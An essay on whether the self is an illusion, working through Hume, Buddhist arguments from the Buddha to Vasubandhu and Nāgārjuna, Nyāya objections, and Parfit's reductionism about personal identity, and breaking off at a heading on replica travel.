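# Is the self an illusion, and what would follow for ethics and suffering?

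## What is denied when the self is called an illusion

People who call the self an illusion deny that a person's thoughts and feelings belong to a single, lasting subject. Buddhist philosophers have taught this for more than two thousand years. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued for a similar view in 1739, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a modern version in the 1980s. Some neuroscientists now agree, because they find no single place or process in the brain that could be such a subject. Most Hindu schools of philosophy disagree, as do the followers of Descartes, who took each person to be a soul. A number of living philosophers also defend the existence of a self, but one much more minimal than a soul.

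People dread their own future pain in a way they do not dread a stranger's. They punish a man for what he did twenty years ago, and many think it wrong to make one person suffer so that another can gain. All of this seems to assume a definite someone whose pain, crime or sacrifice it is. If there is no such someone, these attitudes may have to change, or they may have some other basis.

### Selves and persons

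The word "self" causes much of the trouble. Eric Olson avoids it in *Personal Identity*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He notes that it sometimes just means "person" and often means an unchanging, immaterial subject of consciousness, and that writers often use it with no clear meaning.

Monima Chadha observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy* that Western writers often treat "self" and "person" as synonyms, while classical Indian writers almost never did. She quotes Mark Siderits, a philosopher who works on Indian Buddhism, who says that Buddhists use "self" (*ātman*) for whatever counts as the essence of a body and mind, and "person" (*pudgala*) for the body and mind taken as a whole. Jay Garfield, another philosopher of Buddhism, describes the self that Buddhists reject in more detail in a short piece for IAI.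 It would be one thing that continues through a whole life, has the experiences, performs the actions, owns both the body and the mind, and is what the word "I" refers to.

In this debate, a self is a single owner of experiences that is distinct from them and stays the same over time. A person is the human being whom we name, praise and blame. Most people who deny that selves exist accept that persons do.

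Garfield (2024), in *Losing Yourself*, explains how a person could exist without a self by comparing a person to a role on the stage. When Benedict Cumberbatch plays Hamlet, Hamlet is a Dane and has a troubled relationship with Ophelia, but neither is true of Cumberbatch. If another actor takes over, everything true of Hamlet stays true. Shakespeare's text and four centuries of readers and audiences determine what Hamlet is like, and it would be silly to ask what he was really like apart from the play. Garfield thinks persons also owe their existence to social practice. A body and a stream of mental events do for the person roughly what the actor does for the role, with no need for a self.

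Even the many readers who will say they never believed in such a self may have an everyday conviction of being a self, which could survive the loss of any doctrine about souls. Garfield illustrates this with a story from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Candrakīrti. A man fears that a poisonous snake has got into the wall of his house. He searches the house for an elephant, finds none, and relaxes. Someone who gives up the immortal soul and thinks the matter closed may have made the same mistake.

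Garfield brings out that conviction by asking readers to imagine having someone else's body. He would like to have Usain Bolt's for 9.6 seconds, to feel what it is like to run that fast. He wants to be Garfield with Bolt's body, not to be Bolt, since Bolt is already Bolt and Garfield gains nothing from that. He then repeats the exercise with Stephen Hawking's mind. He concludes that anyone who can imagine these swaps thinks of themselves as something that *has* a body and a mind and could exchange either.

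The philosopher Evan Thompson called this argument invalid in his review of the whole book, published as *Losing Ourselves*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People can imagine many things when prompted without having believed them beforehand, and the exercise may even produce the belief it is meant to uncover. To show that people instinctively take themselves to be selves, Thompson says, Garfield would need an independently tested psychological theory. That seems right, so whether everyone believes in a self is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot settle. Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, makes a similar claim on somewhat better grounds. He argues that people's beliefs about their own survival make sense only if something like a separate self exists, whatever they say about souls.

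### Unity at a time and identity over time

Philosophers have used the self to explain two things. The first is unity at a time. Parfit describes himself typing, seeing the page while he hears the wind outside his window. Something makes these two experiences parts of one consciousness, whereas his seeing and a neighbour's hearing would not be. The second is identity over time, or what makes the experiences of a six-year-old and those of a pensioner parts of one life. Identity here means being one and the same thing, not just very similar, as twins are.

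According to what Parfit calls the Ego Theory, experiences are unified, both at a single time and across a life, because one subject has them all. The Hindu schools of Nyāya and Vedānta argued similarly that only a self could gather many experiences into a single awareness, and that only a lasting self could be aware of its own past. The rival Bundle Theory, which Parfit accepted and traced back to the Buddha, explains both kinds of unity without appealing to a subject. It holds that a life is a long series of mental events tied together by causal relations, such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it.

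Whether a self lasts over time and whether one unifies experience at a given moment are separate questions, so an argument about one may not settle the other. Even if nothing in me lasts from childhood to old age, something may still unify what I see and hear right now. Several of the thinner selves that philosophers still defend are selves of the present moment, which need not last a lifetime.

### Hume's search

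Hume rejected both kinds of unity in *Of Personal Identity*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He was writing against philosophers who thought that we are always aware of a self and are certain that it is simple and stays the same. Hume held that every real idea derives from some impression, meaning a sensation or feeling. The idea of a self that stays the same for a whole life would need an impression that also stays the same for a whole life, but no impression does, since pain gives way to pleasure and grief to joy.

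Hume also looked inward for the self, and each time he found only some particular perception, such as heat or cold, light or shade, love or hatred. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," he wrote. He concluded that human beings are bundles of perceptions in constant movement. He compared the mind to a theatre in which perceptions come and go, but added that we know only of the perceptions, not of any stage or building where they appear.

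The Upaniṣads, the Hindu scriptures that Chadha quotes, describe the self as the seer that nobody sees, so someone who believed in that self would expect Hume's search to fail. Hume's argument about impressions was meant to block this reply. If no experience could give us the idea of such a self, then we do not even understand what we claim to believe in. But the argument works only for those who accept Hume's account of where ideas come from, and many philosophers do not.

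His explanation of why people believe in a self anyway has lasted better. Following a chain of closely related things takes hardly more mental effort than watching one unchanging thing, so we confuse the two. We still call a ship the same ship after carpenters have replaced much of it, and an oak the same oak when no particle of the sapling remains. When we notice the changes and feel uneasy, we invent something hidden that does not change, and in our own case we call it a soul or a self.

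Hume thought that what is really there resembles a republic or commonwealth. Its members are bound by ties of government, and it remains the same republic even if members die and are succeeded by others, and its laws and even its constitution change. In the same way, a person's character and opinions can change while each state of mind goes on causing the next. Garfield makes much the same point about colleges and companies, which keep records, remember their founders and plan for the next decade, although no single part both does the remembering and lasts throughout.

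If persons are like this, some questions about them have no deep answer. Hume called disputes about when a changing thing stops being the same "merely verbal", except where people have imagined some principle that holds the thing together. Parfit's example is a club that stops meeting. Years later, several people start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the old club or a new one just like it? Someone who knows everything that happened has nothing further to find out, and anyone who insists there must be an answer has misunderstood what clubs are.

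In the appendix he added in 1740, Hume admitted that his account of what binds the perceptions together was "very defective". He could not give up the principle that each perception is a separate existence, or the principle that the mind never perceives a real connection between separate existences. He conceded that a simple self in which all the perceptions inhered would have removed the difficulty, but he could find no such self. Anyone who holds a bundle theory still has to explain what binds the perceptions together.

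### Illusion or delusion

Garfield's *What Does No-Self Really Mean?* uses the traditional Indian definition of an illusion as something that exists in one way but appears to exist in another. A mirage is a real pattern of refracted light that looks like water. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Garfield says that we exist as persons but appear to ourselves as selves. He can therefore call the self an illusion without making the absurd claim that nobody exists. The definition also explains how people can find the arguments against the self convincing and still feel exactly as they did before.

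Buddhist texts arguably describe something much closer to a delusion than an illusion. Seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal is harmless, and a person who knows the trick can work around it. A delusion is an emotionally charged belief that resists evidence and damages the life of whoever holds it. Buddhist texts trace greed, pride, jealousy and the fear of death to confusion about the self, and they prescribe years of meditation and moral training as well as argument. On this reading, the confusion is a story people tell about their lives. They notice that they remember last night's concert from the inside, or that their thoughts seem to be theirs, and they explain it by supposing an owner. According to one text, the Buddha once suffered an agonising foot injury and stayed calm. He felt the pain but did not work it into a story about himself.

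One objection to calling belief in a self a delusion is that delusions are malfunctions, whereas nearly everyone has this belief. Defenders of the delusion reading answer that a belief can be normal and still do harm. Garfield is closer to their view than his example of the two lines suggests, since he calls belief in a self a pathology and a cause of suffering.

Whether the self is called an illusion or a delusion affects what one should expect from losing the belief in it. If the self is an illusion like the Müller-Lyer lines, a person could stop believing in it and go on having the same experience without harm. Reasoning alone would not cure a delusion, and a cure should also change how the person feels and behaves.

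### Five positions

"There is no self" can mean several things, depending on what the speaker proposes instead of a self. The table compares the main positions.

| Position | The separate, lasting self | What remains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate self exists | Kept | Persons, each with a self as its essence | Nyāya; Descartes |
| Persons exist but reduce to events (reductionism) | Denied | Persons, whose lives consist only in physical and mental events and the relations between them | Parfit |
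| Persons exist only by convention | Denied | Persons, as social practice and language make them | Candrakīrti, as Garfield reads him |
| There are no persons at all (the strict eliminative view) | Denied | Momentary physical and mental events | Vasubandhu, as Chadha reads him |
| A thinner self survives | Not needed | A self within experience, such as the bare sense that an experience is mine | Dan Zahavi; Thompson |

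The middle rows are not sharply divided. Parfit wrote that a bundle theorist denies persons "in a sense" and accepts them only as a fact about our language, which seems close to the view in the third row. But a reductionist thinks a full description of the events and their relations would leave nothing out about the person, while Garfield, following Candrakīrti, holds that the person is neither the same as those events nor different from them.

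Scholars also disagree about which view particular Buddhist thinkers held. Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of about the fifth century, said that the word "person" is only a name for a collection of events. Siderits takes him to be a reductionist for whom persons are useful fictions. Chadha argues that he wanted to eliminate persons too, because they play the same role as selves and are just as dangerous. Garfield replied in a review of *Selfless Minds* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Vasubandhu rejected only persons who exist independently of convention. Scholars even dispute whether the Buddha denied the self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interpreters who point out that he denied only that any of the aggregates (the five kinds of bodily and mental event that make up a person) is a self, and so may have left room for a self beyond experience. But classical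 Indian philosophers, both Buddhist and Hindu, all took him to deny the self outright.

The last row needs separate treatment because its defenders can accept most of the claims in the no-self arguments. Thompson objects that Garfield changes which self he is attacking. Early in the book, Garfield uses "self" to mean the enduring owner of body and mind, but he later attacks Zahavi, Thompson and others who never believed in such an owner and use the word for a feature of experience itself. Garfield thinks that anyone who redefines the word in this way has changed the subject. Part of this dispute is about the word, but the two sides also disagree about whether experience has this feature at all, and arguing against a soul does nothing to settle that.

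### Whether anything depended on it

If the separate self does not exist, we still have to ask whether ethics ever relied on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, David Shoemaker lists practices that seem to need personal identity. For example, I may hold you responsible for a past act only if you are the one who did it, and my special concern for some future person seems justified only if he will be me. In an earlier version of the entry, Shoemaker wrote that until quite recently philosophers had assumed that identity grounds these concerns, but that work since around the 1970s had cast doubt on this.

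One source of the doubt is Mark Johnston, whose position Chadha summarises as "minimalism". Johnston thinks that our practices of blaming, promising and looking ahead rest on our needs and circumstances, not on a theory of what persons are. If so, a proof that there are no selves would not change them. In *Eliminating Selves and Persons* (2021), Chadha considers the opposite possibility and explores how far praise, blame and compensation would have to change if the Buddhists were right. She offers the result as an alternative to consider, without arguing that anyone should adopt it.

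Garfield holds that belief in a self encourages egoism by putting each of us at the centre of the moral universe. Thompson finds this preposterous, and names Plato, Augustine, Kant, Simone Weil and Iris Murdoch, who all believed in an essential self and condemned selfishness. These examples show that the belief does not logically commit anyone to egoism, but it may still tend to make people selfish, which is a question for psychologists.

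Hume had already distinguished personal identity as it concerns our thought from personal identity as it concerns "our passions or the concern we take in ourselves", and his chapter is about the former. On the latter he remarked only that the causal links between perceptions give us a present concern for our past and future pains and pleasures. Although he had looked for a self and found none, he still expected people to care about their future pain. He did not say whether they have good reason to.

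## The Buddhist case that persons are only names for parts

More than two thousand years before Hume, the Buddha looked for a self among the parts of a person and, like Hume, did not find one. He expected this to change how people live. His best-known argument against a self comes from a short talk that, according to Buddhist tradition, he gave to five monks in a deer park at Benares.

The talk divides a person into the five aggregates, which Struhl (2020) defines in *What Kind of an Illusion Is the Illusion of Self*. Body means matter in general, but especially the flesh and sense organs. Feeling is narrower than the English word and means the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality of a sensation. Perception is recognising an object and sorting it into a category. Mental formations include thoughts, intentions, emotions and wishes. Consciousness is awareness of physical or mental objects.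 When someone bites into a lemon, the tongue is body, the unpleasantness is feeling, recognising the taste as lemon is perception, wanting to spit it out is a mental formation, and being aware of the taste is consciousness.

### Neither lasting nor under control

In Access to Insight's *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta*, the Buddha argues that if the body were the self, it would not cause affliction, and a person could say "Let my form be thus" and have it so. Nobody has that control. He repeats the argument for the other four aggregates. Then he asks the monks whether the body is permanent. They answer that it is impermanent, and that what is impermanent is painful. They agree that nobody should regard such a thing as "this is mine, this is I, this is my self", and they give the same answers about the other aggregates.

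The argument from control depends on the premise that a self would need complete command over everything it is, which isn't obvious. I cannot stop a toothache by wishing, but I can lift my arm. The argument works better against the idea of the self as an inner executive whose orders the body and mind carry out.

Impermanence is harder to dispute, but whether it rules out a self depends on how long a self would have to last. The Cārvākas, Indian materialists, held that the self is the living body and dies with it, so pointing out that bodies die does not refute them. To show they were wrong, a Buddhist has to claim that nothing in a person lasts even from one moment to the next, as later Buddhist philosophers did.

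There is also a gap in the reasoning. Suppose both arguments succeed. They show that no aggregate is a self, but the *ātman* of the Hindu schools was never meant to be one of the aggregates. It was supposed to stand beyond them, observing and directing them. Struhl points out that the Buddhist argument therefore needs a further premise, the third in this list:

1. A self would be permanent and in control.
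2. None of the five aggregates is permanent and in control, and neither are all five together.
3. A person consists of nothing but the aggregates.
4. So no person contains a self.

The Buddha does not argue for the third premise in this talk, so some interpreters can still argue that he did not rule out a self beyond experience. Later Buddhists tried to supply the missing argument by asking how anyone could know about such a self.

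### The king's chariot

*The Questions of King Milinda* is a dialogue between a Buddhist monk, Nāgasena, and Milinda, a Greek king of Bactria in the second century BC, known in Greek as Menander. Nāgasena introduces himself but says that "Nāgasena" is only a name, with no person behind it. The king objects that, if so, nobody is wearing the monk's robe, nobody can receive alms, and nobody is denying that he has a self.

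Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came in a chariot. In the translation in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, the framework, the ropes, the yoke, the spokes or the goad. The king says no each time, and also denies that it is all the parts together or anything outside them. Nāgasena concludes that "chariot" is an empty sound and that the king has lied. In the translation at Ancient Buddhist Texts, the king replies that he has not lied, because the name "chariot" comes into use on account of the pole, the axle, the wheels and the rest. Nāgasena says the king understands chariots perfectly, and that the name "Nāgasena" comes into use in the same way.

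In the Chinese version of the dialogue, the *T 1670B Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra*, the monk denies outright that he is the combination of the five aggregates. *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha* (Anālayo, 2021) compares the two versions and concludes that the Pāli text grew over time, which somewhat obscured how the debate was meant to run.

The weak point is the king's denial that the chariot is all its parts together. Garfield defends it with two cases. A heap of parts fresh from the factory is not yet a chariot, so the parts alone are not enough. The chariot also can't be these particular parts in this arrangement, since the king could replace a wheel and still own the same chariot. Both points are correct, but they could hold even if there is a chariot that consists of some parts this year and others next year. The comparison does show that we don't need a hidden chariot-essence in addition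 to the parts and our habit of naming them.

Even if "chariot" is only a name for parts, "person" may not be. Chariots have no experiences, and believers in a self think that a pain needs someone to feel it, though an axle needs no one. Anyone who argues from the chariot alone assumes that these believers are wrong, which Vasubandhu tried to show.

### Perceived, inferred or neither

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vasubandhu*, Vasubandhu's commentary on the Abhidharma is still the main source on non-Mahāyāna philosophy for Tibetan and East Asian Buddhists. Most of these Buddhists belong to Mahāyāna, a later movement. The commentary ends with his "Refutation of the Theory of a Self", which is written as a debate with one opponent after another.

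The debate presupposes a test for what is ultimately real. Das (2023), in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*, explains it with Vasubandhu's own examples. If I smash a pot, I can no longer think of what is in front of me as a pot. I cannot destroy water by breaking it up, but if I mentally remove its liquidity and visible form, I am no longer thinking of water. Pots and water therefore exist only conventionally. Only simple elements pass the test. On one natural reading, these are individual qualities and events, such as this patch of colour, this heat or this twinge of pain. Vasubandhu argued that each lasts only a moment.

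Vasubandhu therefore distinguishes two kinds of truth. A statement is conventionally true if it assumes that things like pots exist but is useful to accept because it indirectly tracks how the elements are. A statement is ultimately true if it assumes nothing beyond the elements and describes them correctly. He insisted that people who say "the pot exists" are speaking the truth. He treated persons the same way, writing that he had no quarrel with applying the word "self" loosely to the aggregates. Like Siderits, Das therefore considers him a reductionist, not the strict eliminativist Chadha describes.

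Vasubandhu's main argument against a separate self is that we have no evidence for one. In Stcherbatsky's (1919) translation, *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, he allows two ways of knowing that something exists, perception and inference. We perceive colours, sounds and our own thoughts. We cannot perceive our faculty of sight, but we can infer it, because a blind person may have an object in front of him and be paying attention, yet see nothing, so seeing must require another cause that he lacks. Vasubandhu says that nobody perceives a self apart from the aggregates, and that no inference of this sort leads to one.

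Das objects that there could be things nobody can perceive or infer. He suggests that Vasubandhu should claim only that we have no reason to believe in such things, and Struhl presents the argument in much the same way, as an application of Occam's razor. This seems the best version, but it makes the conclusion provisional, because we can still infer a self if even one of the things it was meant to explain requires a lasting subject rather than a stream of momentary events.

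Vasubandhu had a more direct argument against a self that never changes. The Vaiśeṣikas, a Hindu school close to Nyāya, held that the soul produces our thoughts. He asked them why an unchanging soul produces one thought now and a different one later. They answered, in effect, that various forces within the soul make the difference. He replied that the forces are then enough by themselves, and that the soul is like the magic words a quack mutters while ordinary medicine does the curing. I think he wins this exchange. A self that changed along with its thoughts would escape the objection, but its defenders would have to say what about it stays the same.

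Vasubandhu was less successful in showing that *nothing* lasts. An opponent cited deep trance, in which neither body nor mind seems to change. He answered that if nothing changed, the last moment of the trance would be exactly like the first, and the meditator would never wake up. That is a good reason to think something changes during a trance, but other things could still persist throughout.

### Memory, action and rebirth without an owner

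Memory seems to be the hardest thing to explain without a self. Das illustrates Vasubandhu's account with an example. Suppose that years ago I tasted a raspberry sorbet and noticed that it was purple and crunchy. Noticing this left a trace, which lasted only a moment but produced another like it, and this repeated over the years. Eventually, if illness or grief does not interfere, one of these traces produces a conscious memory. The account uses only events, each resembling and causing the next.

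The Nyāya philosophers replied that one person never remembers what another experienced. Suppose Yajñadatta tells Devadatta about blowing out the candles on his own fifth birthday, and years later Devadatta seems to remember blowing them out himself. A causal chain connects the party to the apparent memory, but Devadatta does not remember the party. A believer in the self can explain this by saying that a different self had the experience. Vasubandhu denies that there are such selves, so he needs another explanation.

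He answered by asking what it means to own anything. Caitra owns a cow in the sense that the stream of events we call Caitra causes certain changes in the stream we call the cow. Owning a memory is also a matter of causes. He accepted that not every causal link is enough, but he did not specify which ones are. To exclude Devadatta, he could require that the trace pass from moment to moment within a single stream, rather than through conversation. But then he would need to say what makes a stream single without using the word "person". This gap leaves his account incomplete more than it refutes it, and later Western defenders of similar views faced the same problem.

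Vasubandhu had less trouble explaining action. When people say "Devadatta walks", they think of one thing moving along a road, but he compared the walking to a light that seems to move when new flames appear in new places. In Stcherbatsky's translation, he also said that a memory prompts an inclination, which leads in turn to consideration, a feeling of effort, a motive force and finally the movement. He then asked what part a soul would play in this. He also rejected the definition of an agent as something with free will, because every thought depends on its causes.

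His opponents kept asking who is happy or in pain if there is no self. He replied that pleasure and pain arise in a stream as flowers grow on a tree. Nobody thinks that "the tree has blossomed" requires an inner owner of the blossom, and "I am in pain" can likewise be conventionally true without an inner owner of the pain. The comparison shows that the sentence's grammar doesn't prove there is a self, but it leaves open whether pain, unlike blossom, needs a subject. Those who defend a thinner self, within experience, disagree with him on that point.

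Vasubandhu thought that "I" refers to the aggregates. He argued that we are attached to them, and that people say "I am fat" or "I am old", neither of which could be true of a soul. Das finds neither argument persuasive as it stands, because a Nyāya philosopher will reply that we are attached to the self, and that "I am fat" is a figure of speech, like a driver's "I am parked out the back". Das finds a better defence in a theory he attributes to Vasubandhu, that a word refers to whatever normally prompts competent speakers to use it. On this theory, "I" refers to our bodies and thoughts because our awareness of them prompts us to use the word, even if we all believe that we are talking about a soul.

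Karma raised another difficulty. Buddhists believe that good and bad deeds have results for the doer, sometimes in a later life. The Vaiśeṣikas thought that merit and demerit must be stored in a soul in the meantime, because otherwise a finished action could have no effect. Vasubandhu replied by comparing a deed to a seed. A fruit comes from a flower, which came from a stem, which came from a sprout, which came from the seed, and the seed's influence passes through every stage even though the seed itself has long since rotted. A deed likewise starts a series of changes in the stream, and its result comes from the last of them. He added that a person's weightiest deeds ripen first, then recent ones, then habitual ones.

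He also had to explain why a result does not go on producing results for ever. If someone dyes a citron tree's flowers red, he said, the fruit will be pink, but trees grown from its seeds will bear ordinary yellow citrons. He added that only a Buddha could explain the process more precisely.

This account explains, without appealing to a soul, how a deed could affect the later course of a life. It does not show that the later stages *deserve* what they get, any more than a flower deserves its fruit. Sorabji and Ram-Prasad (2002), in *Is there a continuous self?*, find a related complaint in *The Questions of King Milinda*: if there is no self, the man who is punished is not the man who committed the crime. Nāgasena appeals to the continuing body in reply, but Sorabji and Ram-Prasad observe that Buddhists presumably have to regard the body as a stream too.

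Buddhists explain rebirth in the same way. The last moment of consciousness in one life causes the first in the next, and nothing travels between them. Nāgasena illustrated this with an oil lamp. Indian lamps of the time were too small to burn all night, Garfield explains, so people lit each new lamp from the one that was running out. Whether the flame at dawn is the same as the flame at dusk depends on how we choose to speak, since we already know everything that happened. The example shows how rebirth could occur without a soul, but it isn't evidence that rebirth does occur. Someone who rejects rebirth can still accept the rest of the argument.

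### The Personalists

Some Buddhists thought this left too little of the person. The Vātsīputrīyas, whom modern scholars call Personalists, held that a person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. They argued that a person different from the aggregates would be an eternal soul, and that if the person were the same as the aggregates, there would be no person at all. The Personalists could see themselves as taking a middle position, as the Buddha had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy*, he taught a middle position between a permanent self that passes from life to life and one that death destroys completely.

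They compared the relation to that between fire and fuel. There is no fire without fuel. Fire cannot be entirely different from fuel, they said, because burning fuel contains heat, and it cannot be the same thing, because then what does the burning and what is burnt would be identical. Das suggests that they were emergentists, who thought that when aggregates are related in the right way, a person arises who depends on them but has properties and powers of its own.

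Vasubandhu asked the Personalists whether the person is real or nominal. If it is real, it has its own nature and differs from the aggregates, and they must explain what causes it. If it is nominal, like milk, it is only a name for the aggregates, and he agrees with them. The Personalists rejected both options and said that the person is "conditioned by" the aggregates, but Vasubandhu called these words blind.

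He then argued that fire and fuel, which the comparison treats as "neither the same nor different", are different on either of two readings. If fire depends on fuel as curds depend on the milk they come from, the two exist at different times and so are different things. If fire is the element of heat in a burning log and fuel is the log's other elements, they are different elements.

He also argued by comparing persons to milk. We call something milk because we notice its colour, smell, taste and feel, so the word refers only to those qualities together. Likewise, we call something a person because we notice a body or mental events, so "person" can refer only to those.

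The argument about fire is strong, because the Personalists chose the example and could not make it work. The argument about milk is weaker, because it assumes that a word can refer only to what we notice when we apply it. A listener recognises a tune by hearing notes, but the tune stays the same when it is transposed into another key, so "the tune" does not refer just to those notes. An emergentist could say that we are aware of persons through their aggregates in a similar way. The Personalists needed an example of something a person does that the aggregates, suitably related, could not do. They do not give one in Vasubandhu's report of the debate, and he wins mostly for that reason.

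### Seeing and touching the same thing

The Nyāya school thought it had such examples. Sorabji and Ram-Prasad describe two arguments from Vātsyāyana (c. 400) and Uddyotakara (c. 600). One argues from desire. When I see a mango, I want it because I remember that mangoes are sweet. According to the argument, this desire makes sense only if the same person ate mangoes in the past, wants this one now and will enjoy it.

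The other argument is about the senses. I see the mango and then pick it up, and I recognise that what I am touching is what I saw. Neither sight nor touch can make that judgement alone, because sight does not perceive how the mango feels and touch does not perceive its colour. They argued that there must therefore be a single subject who both sees and touches. Aristotle had argued similarly that one faculty must perceive both white and sweet, since otherwise it would be as if I perceived one and you perceived the other.

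Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a later Nyāya philosopher, extended the argument to language. By the time a listener hears the last syllable of a sentence, the earlier ones have gone, so the listener has to remember what each word meant and combine the meanings according to the rules of grammar. Jayanta thought this would be impossible without a single subject who persists throughout the process.

Vasubandhu replied to the argument about desire with his chain of causes from memory to action, which includes no self. Sorabji and Ram-Prasad suggest that the mango example need not trouble Buddhists, because they do not think the mango is a single thing either, but a bundle of qualities, so there is no single thing for one subject to see and touch. This reply seems too hasty, because people do judge that they are touching what they saw, and a Buddhist should explain how that judgement arises even if it is only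 conventionally true.

Vasubandhu's account of memory provides a better answer. Seeing the mango leaves a trace, which together with the touch causes a later thought. That thought can combine what was seen with what was touched without any subject that was present for both, just as a map can combine the notes of two surveyors when neither walked the whole territory. The same reply covers Jayanta's sentence, provided that the last thought in the series carries traces of the earlier ones.

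The reply removes the need for a lasting subject, but it relies on a single thought in which everything comes together. On Vasubandhu's own theory, a moment of mind already consists of several elements, an awareness along with its feelings, concepts and intentions. He said that these always accompany one another, but I do not think he explains what makes them parts of one mind at that moment, and not just events that happen at the same time. Hume had much the same trouble in his appendix.

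### If the parts are not ultimately real either

So far the Buddhist case has explained persons in terms of something more real. Nāgārjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka school in about the second century, denied that anything is more real than persons. In Stcherbatsky's summary, everyone in the debate agreed that the elements arise only in dependence on one another, and Nāgārjuna concluded from this that they have no substantial existence of their own.

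In the Abhidharma view, a person is only a name for a collection of elements, as a forest is only a name for a collection of trees. Nāgārjuna's followers hold that the elements are no more real than the person, so nobody can say that a person is "really" only aggregates. Candrakīrti sounds like a Personalist when he holds that the person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. But the Personalists refused to call the person merely nominal, whereas Candrakīrti accepts that persons exist by convention and adds that everything else does too.

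An Abhidharma philosopher could object that Nāgārjuna needs a further argument to get from "it has causes" to "it has no nature of its own". Vasubandhu agreed that every element has causes, but his test of reality was whether a thing survives being divided or analysed. A pain depends on a burn to occur, but it isn't made of the burn, and once it has occurred it seems as real as anything could be.

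Madhyamaka also has more to explain about truth. For Vasubandhu, "the pot is full" is conventionally true because of how certain elements are. Madhyamaka denies that any elements are ultimately real, so it needs another way to distinguish useful conventions from mistakes that everyone shares, such as a village's belief that a curse causes its fevers. But it does not have to defend a list of ultimate elements, and the Abhidharma schools never agreed on one. Stcherbatsky mentions one list of 75 and another of 100. The choice between Madhyamaka and Abhidharma also affects Śāntideva's later argument that suffering has no owner, which is easier to make if pains are more real than the people who have them.

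### How belief in a self is said to cause suffering

All of these philosophers regarded the question as practical as well as theoretical. In his talk in the deer park, the Buddha told five monks that someone who sees that the aggregates are not the self turns away from them, loses passion, and is thereby liberated. After the talk, the monks were free "through clinging no more".

The word usually translated as suffering, *dukkha*, covers more than pain. Struhl describes it as an unease that pervades ordinary life and continues even in moments of joy. Its immediate cause is craving, which comes from belief in a self. Das explains that, for Vasubandhu, this belief leads to craving through self-love. We mistake the changing aggregates for a single lasting self and so come to think that there is a basic difference between ourselves and others. We then develop a special concern for these aggregates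 and for whatever belongs to them. This leads us to cling to a body, a reputation and possessions, and since all of them change, we are bound to be disappointed.

The Buddha's monks agreed that whatever is impermanent is painful. This seems false, since people are glad that a toothache doesn't last. The claim makes more sense if it covers only things that people want to keep.

The causation may also run the other way. *Illusion or Delusion?* (Panaïoti, 2021) discusses Miri Albahari's view that the psychological mechanisms behind desire and action also produce the sense of being a self. On this view, wanting something helps create the feeling that there is someone who wants it. If craving and belief in a self sustain each other, this would help explain why Buddhists prescribe meditation and moral training as well as argument. But it would also make it less clear that the belief is the *root*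 of the problem, since a hungry newborn wants milk badly and presumably has no view about whether it will last.

Vasubandhu's own example of life without self-love is the bodhisattva, who could attain enlightenment but delays it to help others. He says bodhisattvas have trained themselves not to see a strict division between self and other, so they withdraw the special concern they had for their own aggregates and care more about other people, even accepting suffering for someone else's well-being. But Vasubandhu also traces ordinary prudence to self-love, so in his view the mistake that makes people cling also makes them prudent. Das's example is saving money, in which someone gives up a pleasure now for comfort in old age.

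## Parfit's case that personal identity is not what matters

Vasubandhu explained memory and action by causes within a single stream of events, but he left open what makes events part of the same stream. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tried to answer that question, and then argued that whether some future person will be me is not worth caring about in itself.

Parfit is a reductionist who accepts that persons exist and that they think, act and feel pain. But he holds that a person consists of nothing more than a brain, a body and a connected series of physical and mental events. No further fact, such as the persistence of a soul, makes a future person me. He takes up Hume's comparison with a commonwealth and applies it to nations. France exists and Ruritania does not, but France's existence involves only its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. In *The unimportance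 of identity*, Parfit later named this view Constitutive Reductionism. A bronze statue illustrates the relation. Melting it destroys the statue but not the lump of bronze, so the two are not the same thing, even though the statue consists only of the bronze.

### Relation R

Suppose that on Monday Anna books a train to visit her sister. On Friday she boards it, remembering the booking and still fond of her sister. The memory, the intention she has carried out, and the lasting affection directly link Friday's Anna to Monday's. Parfit calls this relation psychological connectedness. It comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of such links between two times or only one.

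At seventy, Anna may have very few direct psychological links to herself at ten. But she has many to herself yesterday, who had many to herself the day before, and so on back to childhood. Parfit calls these overlapping chains psychological continuity. He requires Anna to be strongly connected to herself from each day to the next, with at least half as many direct links as hold over a day in nearly every actual life. He uses chains because identity is transitive: if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, as Anna's weak links to her childhood show, so identity can't consist in it.

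Relation R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause. Normally the cause is the continued existence of a brain, but Parfit thinks any cause would be good enough. If artificial eyes gave a blind man the same visual experiences as natural ones, it would be odd for him to object that they weren't the normal cause of sight.

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler objected to accounts of this kind. He argued that I can remember only my own experiences, so memory presupposes that I am the same person and cannot explain what makes me so. Parfit replies with a wider notion, quasi-memory, which does not require that the experience was mine. He imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been. She quasi-remembers the strike because Paul did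 see it and her apparent memory comes from his experience.

Jane has not become Paul, because a few stray links are not enough. Vasubandhu lacked this reply when his opponents described Devadatta seeming to remember another man's birthday party. Mental events form a single stream when huge numbers of such links overlap from day to day, and we can say this without using the word "person".

Parfit says less about what unites several experiences at one moment. He thinks it needs no deep explanation that one state of awareness can include both hearing a bell strike and seeing ravens fly past. He grants that in one sense he has only redescribed the unity. Hume, who was troubled by the same problem in his appendix, might not have been satisfied.

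### Travelling by replica

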